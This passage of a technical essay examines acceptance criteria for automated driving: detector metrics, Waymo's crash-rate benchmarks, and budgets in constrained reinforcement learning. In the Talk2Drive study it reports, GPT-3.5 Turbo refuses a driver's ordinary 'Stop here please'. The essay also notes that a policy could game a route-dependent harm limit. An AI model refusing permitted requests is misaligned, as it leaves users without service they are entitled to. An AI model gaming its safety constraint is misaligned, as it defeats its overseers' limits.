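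Precision depends on the detector and on the share of test images that contain a sign. Suppose a detector finds 95% of signs and reports a false one in 1% of frames without a sign. If half the test images contain a stop sign, 99% of its detections are correct. On a road with 200 signs per 1,000 miles, about one frame in 100 shows a stop sign within 80 metres, so about half of its detections are false. Hawkins asks for equal numbers of each sign type in the training data but notes that the verification data should not be balanced in this way.

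Position is the hardest of the three to recover from the score. If a single camera judges distance from the apparent size of the sign, a box that is 10% too small in both directions places a sign at 80 metres almost 9 metres too far away. Its IoU can still be 0.81, although the error is seven times the permitted 1.2 metres. (Hawkins does not state the IoU at which a box counts as correct. A common choice is 0.5.)

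Hawkins requires the developers to justify the 0.90 by validating it against all three original requirements. For position, he asks them to show that a box with too little overlap also violates the distance limit. The safety argument needs the converse, that every box violating the distance limit has too little overlap. The box in the example above is a counterexample, because it violates the limit but has enough overlap. It would be safer to keep the three requirements separate and use the mAP only to compare candidate networks.

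### Weather, data and the fog test

A further requirement extends the 0.90 to a range of conditions: four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, sign obstruction and sign damage. If the 0.90 applies only to the average over these conditions, a detector can pass while failing in one of them. Suppose it raises no false alarms and finds 95% of signs in ordinary weather but only 30% in dense fog. If 5% of the images show dense fog, it scores 0.92 overall.

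Testing each combination separately takes a lot of data. The six features have 1,728 combinations, and Hawkins requires samples of every viable one. The example dataset contains about 52,000 images of 43 sign types, an average of less than one image for each sign type in each combination. The developers set aside a fifth of the images for internal tests.

The images come from German roads, but the car is meant for the United Kingdom, so the developers removed signs that British roads do not have. The camera that took the images differs from the car's but has the same resolution and comparable performance. Too few images showed heavy rain, so the developers added synthetic ones. They generated fog with simple mathematical models, and rain and glare with generative AI. They also used altered images for verification. If the same method produces the fog for training and for testing, a good score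 may show only that the network has learned to detect signs in that kind of artificial fog.

People outside the development team assembled the verification data. Hawkins wants the detector to be at least as good in fog as a competent human driver, but the test he reports compares it with the 0.90 threshold. The chosen network stayed above the threshold up to a haze setting of 0.5, but Hawkins does not relate that setting to the four fog levels. If the network fails in thicker fog, the developers must improve it or ask the vehicle engineers to limit the fog in which the car may operate.

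### A lidar target under new conditions

A detector that meets a target in clear weather may miss it in rain. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether a target met under one set of conditions is also met under another, using a lidar detector for cars. They combined four separately trained networks into one detector and used recordings from two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. The detector rejected a box if its uncertainty exceeded a threshold. One measure of uncertainty was how much the networks' estimates of the box's position and size differed, and the other was how low their confidence scores were for a car being there. The main target was for wrong boxes to make up at most 1% of accepted boxes, averaged over frames.

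The researchers chose each threshold in one condition and applied it unchanged in another, switching between near and far cars, clear weather and rain, or the two datasets with their separately trained detectors. A statistical test then showed that the target was met, that it was missed, or that the result was inconclusive. They repeated every test with five random splits of the data.

With each frame counted as independent evidence, 168 of 240 tests were conclusive. At the 1% limit, thresholds based on disagreement about the bounding box failed in all five divisions when moved from nuScenes to KITTI. Some transfers between near and far cars also failed, but none between clear weather and rain. At the looser 10% limit, thresholds moved to rain or to far cars failed in at least four of the five divisions for at least one uncertainty measure.

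The better results at 1% are only partly reassuring, because thresholds that still met this limit after a transfer kept at most 29% of the correct boxes. Under the target, a frame with no accepted boxes counts as error-free, so a detector that rejected every box would pass. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target that limits missed cars.

The study also shows how a summary score can hide a decline in performance. The score measures how well the uncertainty values separate correct boxes from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one transfer from clear weather to rain, it rose from 0.844 to 0.856, while the average share of wrong boxes among those accepted rose from 9% to 17%. Wrong boxes were more common in the rain recordings and were spread differently over the frames. The rain may not be the cause, since those recordings also came from other places with different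 traffic.

Most of the clear answers disappeared when the researchers counted whole recordings instead of frames. Consecutive frames show the same cars on the same road, and ISO/PAS 8800 lists nearly identical frames in training and test data as a lack of independence. When the researchers counted recordings, only 5 of the 240 tests gave a clear answer, all of them passes at the 10% limit. For a 1% limit, they would have needed at least 299 recordings per condition without a wrong accepted box to choose a threshold, and another 368 per condition to test it. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, of which 24 show rain in daylight.

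The study covers one network design and one type of object, and the nuScenes networks received only about half their usual training, so the error rates it reports are weak evidence of how a commercial detector would perform. The need for independent data, however, applies to other detectors too. For the stop-sign detector, each approach to a sign counts as one independent test at best. To show at 95% confidence that the detector misses no more than one sign in 200, a team needs 598 approaches without a miss. These approaches contain about 34,000 frames, but having many frames per approach does not reduce the number of approaches required.

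### Value alignment and reward modelling

ISO/PAS 8800 is less detailed about systems that choose actions. Its section on deriving safety requirements for machine learning addresses supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples such as images of signs. The standard also defines value alignment, roughly as behaviour that fits human values and what people intend the system to do. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, found only a few short sections on value alignment. These sections list five suggested methods: adversarial testing, ethical frameworks, value specification, reward modelling and robustness testing.

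Reward modelling is the method closest to training a driving policy. Developers typically collect human judgements of which behaviour is better, train a model to predict those judgements, and use its score as the reward. Feakins and colleagues describe this as resource-intensive and generally a task for the company that builds the original model, so a carmaker that buys a finished language model may be unable to do it. A learned reward can rank a smooth stop above a harsh one, but it does not limit how often the car may fail to stop, as an acceptance criterion must.

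One study tested four language models in Talk2Drive, an open-source program that turns a driver's spoken requests into commands for the car. Each model received 30 requests, for motorways, junctions and car parks. The fastest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, took an average of 1.8 seconds from speech to command, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 25 metres. The slowest response, from Gemini 3 Flash Preview, took 105 seconds. When a driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request.

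The models agreed with a simple keyword rule on 57% to 70% of the requests. This agreement is a poor measure of safety because the rule itself responds to "Please speed up" with a change to the left lane. Thirty requests are also too few to estimate how often such failures occur, and newer models have since replaced all four. The refusal still matters for the choice of metric because the program transcribed the request correctly and failed only in choosing an action, so a perception test would have recorded no error.

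### From a detector's errors to a policy's cost

In a constrained Markov decision process, the cost depends on what happens during the drive, for example 1 each time the car enters a junction without stopping at the sign. Missing the sign in one frame may add no cost, because the detector may find it in the next frame, a map may contain it, or the car may already be stopping behind another vehicle.

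Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, try to bridge the gap with a formula like the one in Annex C, but they start from the probability of each perception error and add up the results. They treat the planning software as a negligible source of risk because engineers can verify it thoroughly in simulation. That assumption is hard to defend for a learned policy. Even with a perfect detector, such a policy might roll through an empty junction because its reward favours short journeys.

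The policy also affects how well the detector performs. If the car approaches junctions at 20 km/h instead of 50, the camera records 144 frames of the sign instead of 57, and the car needs less distance to stop. The same detector can therefore lead to very different costs under two policies, so a developer cannot use the detector's permitted error rate as the budget *d*. The developer would have to measure how often the complete car fails to stop, and repeat the measurement whenever the detector or the policy changes.

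If one network maps sensor data directly to steering and braking, it may have no separate sign detector to test. Developers can train such a network to mark signs as an additional output, but a correct mark does not prove that the driving output depends on it. The requirement then has to limit a behaviour, for example to at most one failure to stop per 40,000 stop signs. This limit is easier to relate to harm than an mAP score is, because each failure is a single event on the road. Engineers do not have to divide it between perception and planning, but they still have to derive it from the harm that such failures cause.

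But verification becomes harder, because engineers can no longer use the BMW paper's method of testing sensor channels separately and combining the results. To demonstrate at most one failure in 40,000 approaches with 95% confidence, they would need to test the complete car on about 120,000 approaches without a failure. At 200 signs per 1,000 miles, that would take 600,000 miles of driving for one type of sign. They would have to start again if a new version of the network changed how the car drove.

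## Waymo's comparison with human drivers

A large fleet can drive 600,000 miles in a day or two. Waymo runs driverless taxis in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, and by the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo publishes its mileage, which other American operators release only partially or not at all, so outsiders can calculate its crash rates and compare them with those of human drivers. The human rate is also an estimate, and it affects the comparison as much as the fleet's own record does.

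### Results by severity

On its safety data hub, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
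| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The hub shows its confidence intervals as error bars. The counts in the table are calculated from the hub's percentages and differences, and the table's intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation on those counts. These intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes and treat the human figure as known.

The reduction differs widely between types of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, and 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with 169, and these now make up almost half of the fleet's injury crashes. Injury crashes were also lower for each group of vulnerable road users: pedestrians (7 compared with 93), cyclists (9 compared with 65) and motorcyclists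 (8 compared with 43).

### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo gets data on its own crashes from the reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires of every operator. Unlike BMW's rule, Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved. It excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car or the car was legally parked, because police databases do not list such vehicles either. For example, if a Waymo car brakes and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the comparison omits that crash.

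Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and estimated miles driven in the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because when two human drivers collide, both drivers' miles are included in the total. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles driven. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower figure would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

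NHTSA estimates that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo divides the police-reported injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696 and the reduction from 82% to 74%. Waymo does not correct the other two outcomes because it has no estimate of how many such crashes go unreported. If some are unreported, the true human rates are higher and the reductions are larger than the table shows.

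The last step reweights the human crash rates to match where the fleet drives. In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs. They do a quarter of their driving in the centre, so their average is 3. A robotaxi fleet does three quarters of its driving in the centre and has 2.15 crashes per million miles, 28% fewer than the human average. If human drivers divided their miles between the two areas as the fleet does, their rate would be 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5, and the fleet's reduction would be 57%.

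The earlier *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) did not include this step. It found 80% fewer injury crashes, which is close to today's figure, but the two numbers do not form a trend because the method changed. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered 56.7 million miles, used the reweighting, and introduced the eleven crash types used in the breakdown above.

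### San Francisco under three benchmarks

*Rise of the machines*, the independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, removes minor crashes from the count for automated vehicles rather than adding unreported crashes to the count for human drivers. Its three researchers read accounts of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, which they found possible in 22% of cases. On this basis, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%) over about 50 million miles through 2024, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

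The results by city were less even. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin it had 3% more, though that figure is based on two crashes. On its own hub, Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes, 90%, in San Francisco. The table compares Waymo's current rate there, 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, with different human benchmarks.

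| Human benchmark for San Francisco | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's figure from police reports, 2022–2024 | 1.27 | 47% |
| Same figure, corrected for unreported crashes | 1.87 | 64% |
| Waymo's figure, corrected and reweighted to its routes | 6.71 | 90% |

The first row is unfair to Waymo, because the 0.67 includes minor crashes that a human driver might not have reported. After removing those, the institute's researchers found 0.31 injury crashes per million miles, which is 76% below 1.27.

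In Phoenix and Los Angeles, correcting for unreported crashes alone brings the institute's human injury rates very close to Waymo's. In San Francisco, the rates still differ by a factor of 3.6 after the correction. Location probably explains most of this difference, since the institute used the whole urbanised area around the city, while Waymo gives most weight to the dense streets where its customers travel. The difference is still large enough to deserve an outside check, and Waymo publishes the necessary mileage and crash counts for small map cells.

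Some errors in the comparison favour human drivers. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for this because the human mileage data are annual averages. In the institute's data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's fleet does more of its driving at night than human drivers do, the human benchmark is too low.

NHTSA collects the crash reports mainly to find defects and did not design them for comparisons with human drivers. In June 2025 it raised the damage threshold for reporting minor crashes, so Waymo (2025) had to adapt its method. Operators must still report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that adding mileage to such reports solves a central problem with raw crash counts, but cautions that the comparison is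 valid only to the extent that geography, road type and operating conditions match.

### Deaths

Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries and publishes no separate rate for deaths, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. The institute's data show roughly how close Waymo is to having enough. Human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one every 45 million miles. At that rate, they would have had about six over Waymo's 271 million miles.

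The conclusion depends on how many of Waymo's three serious crashes were fatal. If none was, its rate of fatal crashes is at most half the human rate, at 95% confidence. If all three were, the best estimate is half the human rate, with a 95% interval from a tenth of that rate to one and a half times it. The count of three may also rise, because Waymo lists a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. The human rate is also not matched to Waymo's routes. In the institute's study, nearly half of the fleet's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Deaths are rarer on such streets, so a matched benchmark could be lower and take longer to beat.

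To show that fatal crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes, the fleet would need to drive about 750 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo also points to a simulation of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about human mistakes, but a reconstruction of human crashes leaves out crashes that only an automated car would cause. In 2023, an automated car operated by Cruise, a rival company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

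### What Waymo checks before release

Waymo uses twelve criteria, rather than the hub, to decide whether new software is safe enough. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues published the criteria in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025). According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company also applies them to new vehicles and new cities.

Four of the criteria measure driving performance against numerical thresholds or benchmarks. One sets a minimum score for each group of simulated conflicts in collision avoidance tests. Another compares predicted collision rates, in crashes per million miles at each severity, with a human benchmark. A third sets target rates for improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars, and the fourth sets them for violations of important traffic rules. The criterion for pedestrians and cyclists is a qualitative judgement, although it uses collision rates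 from the other criteria. Most of the remaining criteria concern processes such as cybersecurity, the handling of software bugs and monitoring in service.

Favarò and colleagues publish none of the numerical targets, and argue that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. They also consider it impossible at present to add up all sources of risk into one figure, which BMW's framework tries to do for a much narrower system. Senior managers weigh the twelve results together, and no single criterion automatically decides the outcome. A safety board then approves the release and can limit the fleet's total mileage, the cities where it runs and the speed of the rollout. Capping mileage limits the total harm if the prediction is wrong, but does not reduce the risk per mile.

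The predicted rate combines collisions and near misses from testing and earlier operation, some of them replayed in simulation to see what would have happened otherwise. It is available before the new software carries passengers, but its accuracy depends on how realistically the simulation represents other road users. The measured rate uses real crashes and is available only later. Because Waymo pools data from all its software versions, this rate mostly reflects older ones. Splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes for firm conclusions, and Waymo points out that recent versions account for a growing share of the miles.

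A new version would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate of such crashes is below the human rate. The whole fleet could drive that far within weeks, but the public would be exposed to the risk in the meantime. Waymo describes the later data as confirmation of its predictions. Outsiders cannot verify this from the paper because it gives no predicted rates to compare with the measured ones.

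### The attentive driver

The collision avoidance tests use a different benchmark from the hub. Waymo compares its software with a model of a driver who is "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict", or NIEON. Like the UN's competent and careful driver, this model excludes drunk and distracted driving. The idea goes back at least to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), in which the company wanted a benchmark based on a nominally safe driver and not only on "drivers at their worst". In each test, another road user creates a conflict and the software must respond. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how engineers simulate each scenario, record collisions and serious injuries, and repeat some scenarios on a test track to check the simulation's accuracy.

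Even a system that clearly beats the average driver can do worse than an attentive driver. Suppose 85% of drivers in a given conflict are attentive and collide 2% of the time, while the other 15% are drunk or distracted and collide 20% of the time. The average collision rate is 4.7%. A system that collides 3% of the time has 36% fewer collisions than the average driver but 50% more than an attentive one.

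As in the parked-van example, the comparison does not count the benefit of slowing down before the conflict begins. Waymo also cannot derive an on-road crash rate from NIEON, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

### Objections and replies

The institute's researchers consider the average driver an important baseline but do not equate beating it with being safe. Waymo replies that the hub measures the effect on current traffic, and that it uses its release criteria to decide what is safe enough. Separating the two is reasonable, but the answer to what is safe enough then depends on criteria whose targets are not public.

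Professional drivers are another possible benchmark. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human drivers for Uber and other ride-hail services. Over about a million miles, Waymo's crash rate was below the human benchmark and Cruise's was well above it, so one company's record is weak evidence about another's. Waymo objects that no public source covers both crashes and mileage for ride-hail drivers across a wide range of outcomes. Using drivers of newer cars as the benchmark makes less difference. Waymo's study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021.

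Empty cars also lower the injury rate, because they have no occupants to injure. In the institute's sample, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashed cars were empty, and 81% of those crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% when the car was occupied. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to everyone, including people outside its car, and that crashes with a deployed airbag, which do not depend on occupancy, have fallen by the same 82%. The airbag figure is persuasive evidence that empty cars may explain part of the reduction in injuries but can hardly explain most of it.

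The institute's researchers add that robotaxis could offset some of the benefit by increasing traffic. According to Waymo, total mileage would have to rise by more than 80% before crashes increased. That figure is too low for miles that replace human driving, since at 18% of the human crash rate the fleet could drive more than five miles for each one it replaced before crashes increased. But when a robotaxi replaces a train journey or a walk, the comparison with human drivers no longer applies, and even the first mile may add risk.

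Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The results, including the 82% reduction, therefore apply to that environment and are not evidence about rural roads.

### National averages as acceptance criteria

Two papers published by SAE International, an engineering association, question the use of national crash data to set acceptance criteria under ISO 21448. In *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets*, Madala, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues (2022) object that such criteria average across states and often ignore the operational design domain and the characteristics of drivers. They also criticise test distances set without minimum requirements for the scenarios encountered.

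Waymo's data support the first objection. Its human benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Even a limit set at the average for its five areas, 3.77, would allow a system in Phoenix to cause nearly twice as many injury crashes as human drivers there, but would require a system in San Francisco to cause 44% fewer.

In the second paper, *Strategies to Define Reasonable Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets for SOTIF Assurance* (2023), Madala, Erdos and colleagues discuss criteria as low as 10⁻¹² incidents per hour or mile, which require around 10¹³ miles of testing. Human drivers have a fatal crash about once in 4.5 × 10⁷ miles, so a criterion that strict is not a human benchmark. They propose accounting for operating conditions, vehicle lifetime, average mileage and the length of the road network. They also ask whether figures from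 276 million American vehicles suit a fleet of 100.

The fleet's size affects how much evidence it produces and the total harm, but it is a poor reason to change the permitted rate, because each person who meets one of its cars faces the same risk per encounter as with a larger fleet. If each of the 100 cars drives 50,000 miles a year, human drivers covering the same distance would have a fatal crash about once in nine years. The fleet's own record therefore can't demonstrate anything about deaths, since even a bad system might kill nobody.

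### A limit that moves with the route

As a constraint on a driving policy π, a comparison like Waymo's requires the policy's harm to stay below a fraction of human harm on the same roads. For each severity *x*,

$$R_x(\pi) \;\le\; \rho_x \sum_a w_a(\pi)\, h_{x,a} .$$

R_x is the policy's crash rate per million miles, h_{x,a} is the human rate in area *a*, and w_a is the share of the policy's miles driven in that area. The fraction ρ_x is at most 1, and a value of 0.5 would require half the human rate. As far as its publications show, Waymo does not train its software this way. Favarò and colleagues add that the metrics they use to track progress between releases are not meant as cost functions.

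The policy's rate and the human rate are both estimates, so an assessor should compare a high estimate of the policy's rate with a low estimate of the human rate. At the upper end of its 95% interval, Waymo's fleet had the equivalent of 212 injury crashes, against a human benchmark of 1,024. It would therefore meet a limit of half the human rate unless the benchmark is more than 2.4 times the true human figure.

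The dependence on *w* is harder to deal with. In the invented city, the fleet has 2.4 injury crashes per million miles in the centre, where human drivers have 6, and 1.4 in the suburbs, where human drivers have 2. The limit is half the human rate.

| Share of the fleet's miles in the centre | Fleet's crash rate | Human rate on the same streets | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.65 | 3 | 1.5 | fails |
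| 75% | 2.15 | 5 | 2.5 | passes |

When the policy moves to the more dangerous streets, it has 30% more crashes per mile but begins to pass. Each mile in the centre raises its allowance by more than it raises its crash rate, so an algorithm trained under this constraint can learn to drive more of those miles. The effect is limited for Waymo's fleet because customers decide where most trips begin and end, though the software still chooses the route and where the car goes between trips.

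A developer can remove the incentive by calculating the human benchmark from the routes people would take for the same trips, instead of from the policy's own route. The limit for each trip would be half the harm that human drivers would cause on their usual routes. If human drivers would do a quarter of the driving for those trips in the centre, the limit stays at 1.5 for trips of the same length, and the detour through the centre exceeds it. Because the limit is set per trip, driving further doesn't raise it. The developer needs data on the routes people choose as well as the crash rates on each street.

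## Driving policies trained under a cost constraint

A limit on harm affects a driving policy only if the training algorithm can use it. Researchers have trained simulated cars under cost budgets for years, and the cars' collision rates fell. But those budgets were far looser than any acceptance criterion, and the usual algorithm stops working long before a budget becomes that strict.

### The Lagrangian method

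The usual algorithm turns the budget into a price. It attaches a multiplier μ to the cost and searches for the policy π that maximises

$$J_R(\pi) - \mu\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big),$$

where J_R is the expected reward per episode, J_C the expected cost and *d* the budget. Training repeats four steps. The software runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, averages their cost to get an estimate Ĵ_C, adjusts the policy so that reward minus μ times cost goes up, and then updates the price:

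$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \mu + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\big).$$

The step size η sets how fast the penalty weight on collisions changes. The weight rises when the policy exceeds the collision limit and falls when the policy is below it. The weight never drops below zero, because a negative weight would reward collisions.

In an invented example, a car at a junction can pull out at once or wait for a gap. Pulling out earns a reward of 10 and ends in a collision 5% of the time, while waiting earns 4 and ends in a collision 0.1% of the time. Each collision has a cost of 1, the budget is 0.01 and η is 100. At μ = 0 the policy pulls out, and each update raises μ by 100 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 4. Waiting becomes the better choice once μ exceeds 6/0.049, or about 122, which takes 31 updates. The policy then waits, its cost falls below the budget, and μ drops by 0.9 per update until pulling out is the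 better choice again.

From then on, the policy alternates between pulling out, in about 18% of updates, and waiting. Its average collision rate over these updates meets the limit, but neither version meets it exactly. The version that pulls out collides at five times the allowed rate, and the other waits more than it needs to. If training stops while the policy is pulling out, the developer keeps the unsafe version.

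Real policies can choose intermediate speeds, which reduces the swings but does not eliminate them. In *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026), two Lagrangian methods for steering a vehicle along a planned path oscillated in both tracking error and safety. Raising one method's starting multiplier from 4 to 6 worsened tracking without significantly improving safety, though each result comes from a single random seed. In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that learn from images, the Lagrangian method stayed close to its budget but fluctuated around it, and often earned the lowest reward of the methods tested.

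An influential earlier paper, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), keeps each new policy close to the previous one and chooses the change that raises reward while keeping the predicted cost within the limit, instead of slowly adjusting a penalty weight. In theory, every update then satisfies the constraint. The steps that guarantee this are too small to be practical, so the published algorithm approximates them.

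### A junction with a cyclist and a tailgater

Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BAP-SRL*, trained a car to cross one signalled junction in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They made every episode dangerous by having a cyclist run a red light, sometimes after pretending to yield, while one car follows a metre behind the trained car and another drives alongside it. Successful crossings take about 17 seconds.

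Each collision adds 50 to a cost that has a separate budget of 0.1 for each of the three road users. Without discounting, this permits one collision per road user in 500 episodes, or 0.2%. Three further budgets limit a continuous risk cost, which rises as the time to a predicted collision falls below 1.5 seconds and as the likely impact becomes more severe. The reward also penalizes collisions, so even the unconstrained baselines were trained to avoid them.

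The researchers tested the finished policies over 100 episodes. In the table, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard learning algorithm with no cost constraint, and PPO-Lagrangian adds the Lagrange multiplier to it.

| Method | Any collision | Cyclist | Car behind | Car beside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 44% | 36% | 0% | 8% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 34% | 21% | 4% | 9% |
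| PPO-Lagrangian | 23% | 16% | 6% | 1% |
| BAP-SRL | 9% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Implied budget | | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The new method completed 90% to 92% of crossings, depending on the manoeuvre. It still exceeded its collision budgets by factors of 10 to 20.

 

The three constrained methods in the table also seem to have shifted some of the risk to rear-end collisions. The car behind never hit the car trained with unconstrained PPO, but it hit the cars trained with these methods in 3% to 6% of episodes, probably because they braked with only a metre to spare.

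During training, the cyclist's constraint pushes the policy toward braking and the tailgater's pushes it the opposite way, so their effects partly cancel out. Lian and colleagues' method therefore reweights the constraints from moment to moment and gives the cyclist a higher base priority. Without that priority, the total collision rate doubled to 18%, and the rate of collisions with the cyclist rose from 2% to 9%.

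The 9% is a collision rate per staged emergency. To convert it into a rate per hour, a developer would need to know how often such emergencies arise, as in BMW's scenario formula. If one arose every 1,000 hours, the rate would be 9 × 10⁻⁵ collisions per hour. The simulated car received the exact position of every road user, so the 9% excludes collisions caused by perception errors, which are the main concern of ISO 21448.

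### Merging onto a motorway

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used the simpler simulator highway-env in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*. The car starts on a ramp and has a 70-metre zone to merge into traffic travelling at 17 to 27 m/s. Twice a second, it decides whether to speed up, slow down, hold its speed or change lane, and an episode lasts about 11 or 12 seconds. It incurs costs for collisions, predicted problems such as running out of ramp, and unnecessary manoeuvres. A rule-based shield replaces actions it predicts will be unsafe.

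In 400 test episodes at each of three traffic densities, the full method merged successfully in 99.0% to 99.5% of episodes and collided in 0.3% to 0.5%. At a rate of 0.5%, a commuter who merged twice a day would crash about once every hundred days. The same learning algorithm without the constraint or shield collided in 0.5% to 1.0% of episodes. That is about nine collisions in all 1,200 episodes, compared with about five for the full method, and chance could explain the difference. Ordinary PPO collided in 0.3% to 1.8% of episodes, and a conventional planner that searches a grid of possible paths collided in 1.0% to 2.7%.

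The constraint had a clearer effect on cost, reducing the average in dense traffic from 0.44 to 0.23. The shield reduced it further, to 0.02.

### Where the budgets come from

Neither group derived its budget from a safety standard or accident data. Lian and colleagues list theirs among the training settings, next to the size of the neural network. Li and colleagues calculate a value between 0 and 0.1 from the user's risk preference and the traffic density, using rules based on human judgement. For example, a risk preference of 45% and fairly light traffic give a budget of 0.0595. Li and colleagues also tried four fixed budgets from 0.001 to 0.1 and got the best results at 0.01.

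Letting the user choose the setting makes sense for comfort, but it would be hard to defend as an acceptance criterion because people in other cars bear part of the risk and have no say in the choice.

No published driving experiment appears to derive the constraint limit used in training from an acceptance criterion. *When and How Severely* (2026) comes close by including a limit on the rate of severe errors in an ISO 21448 safety argument, but it uses that limit to evaluate a driving model under sensor noise, not to train the model.

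### Why a realistic budget gives almost no signal

Suppose an acceptance criterion leads to a budget of *d* = 4 × 10⁻⁸ harmful events per episode, equivalent to 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour on a 24-minute trip. If the developer simulates 10,000 episodes per update, a policy exactly at the limit has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of producing any harmful events in that batch. A policy with 100 times the allowed rate would produce at least one in about 4% of updates.

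In all other updates Ĵ_C is zero, and μ falls by η*d* until it reaches zero. How fast it falls depends on how the developer scales the cost. If an event costs 1 and η is 0.035, the value that Lian and colleagues use, μ falls by about 10⁻⁹ per update and in practice stays where the developer set it. If the developer instead multiplies both cost and budget by 25 million, so that the budget is 1, a μ that starts at 1 reaches zero after 29 updates, and there is a 99% chance that no event has occurred by then. When an event does occur, μ jumps to about 87. Whichever scale the developer chooses, μ is almost no guide to how dangerous the current policy is.

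When the multiplier μ is 0, cost has no effect on the policy update. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a final multiplier of 0.00 for PPO-Lagrangian in a test with a simulated robot. The robot hit walls in 6.0% of cases with PPO-Lagrangian and 3.7% with unconstrained PPO. This difference is within the variation between runs, so the constraint had no visible benefit.

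Fixing μ at a high value does not solve the problem, because the policy also depends on accurate predictions of which actions cause the harm. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) demonstrates this with two actions. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the unsafe action has reward 1 and cost 1. A learned model trained without any examples of the unsafe event predicts zero cost for both, so the policy picks the unsafe action whatever the value of μ. Even if real accidents then drive μ up without limit, the penalty stays at zero because it is μ multiplied by the predicted cost.

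Larger batches would help in principle. Estimating a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁸ to within about 20% takes around 25 events, and therefore some 600 million episodes per update. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* provides a formula for the batch size that keeps policies near their limit throughout training. For a margin as small as *d* and a 5% chance of error per update, it gives at least 5 × 10¹⁵ episodes. The formula overestimates the batch size needed for rare events because it assumes the largest possible variance. Both figures far exceed the total number of episodes in the junction experiment (roughly 12,000) and the merging experiment (roughly 22,000).

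The junction budget was already close to the lowest collision rate that one update's data could measure. Each update used roughly 600 episodes, in which a policy at its limit would collide about once with each road user.

### Charging for near misses

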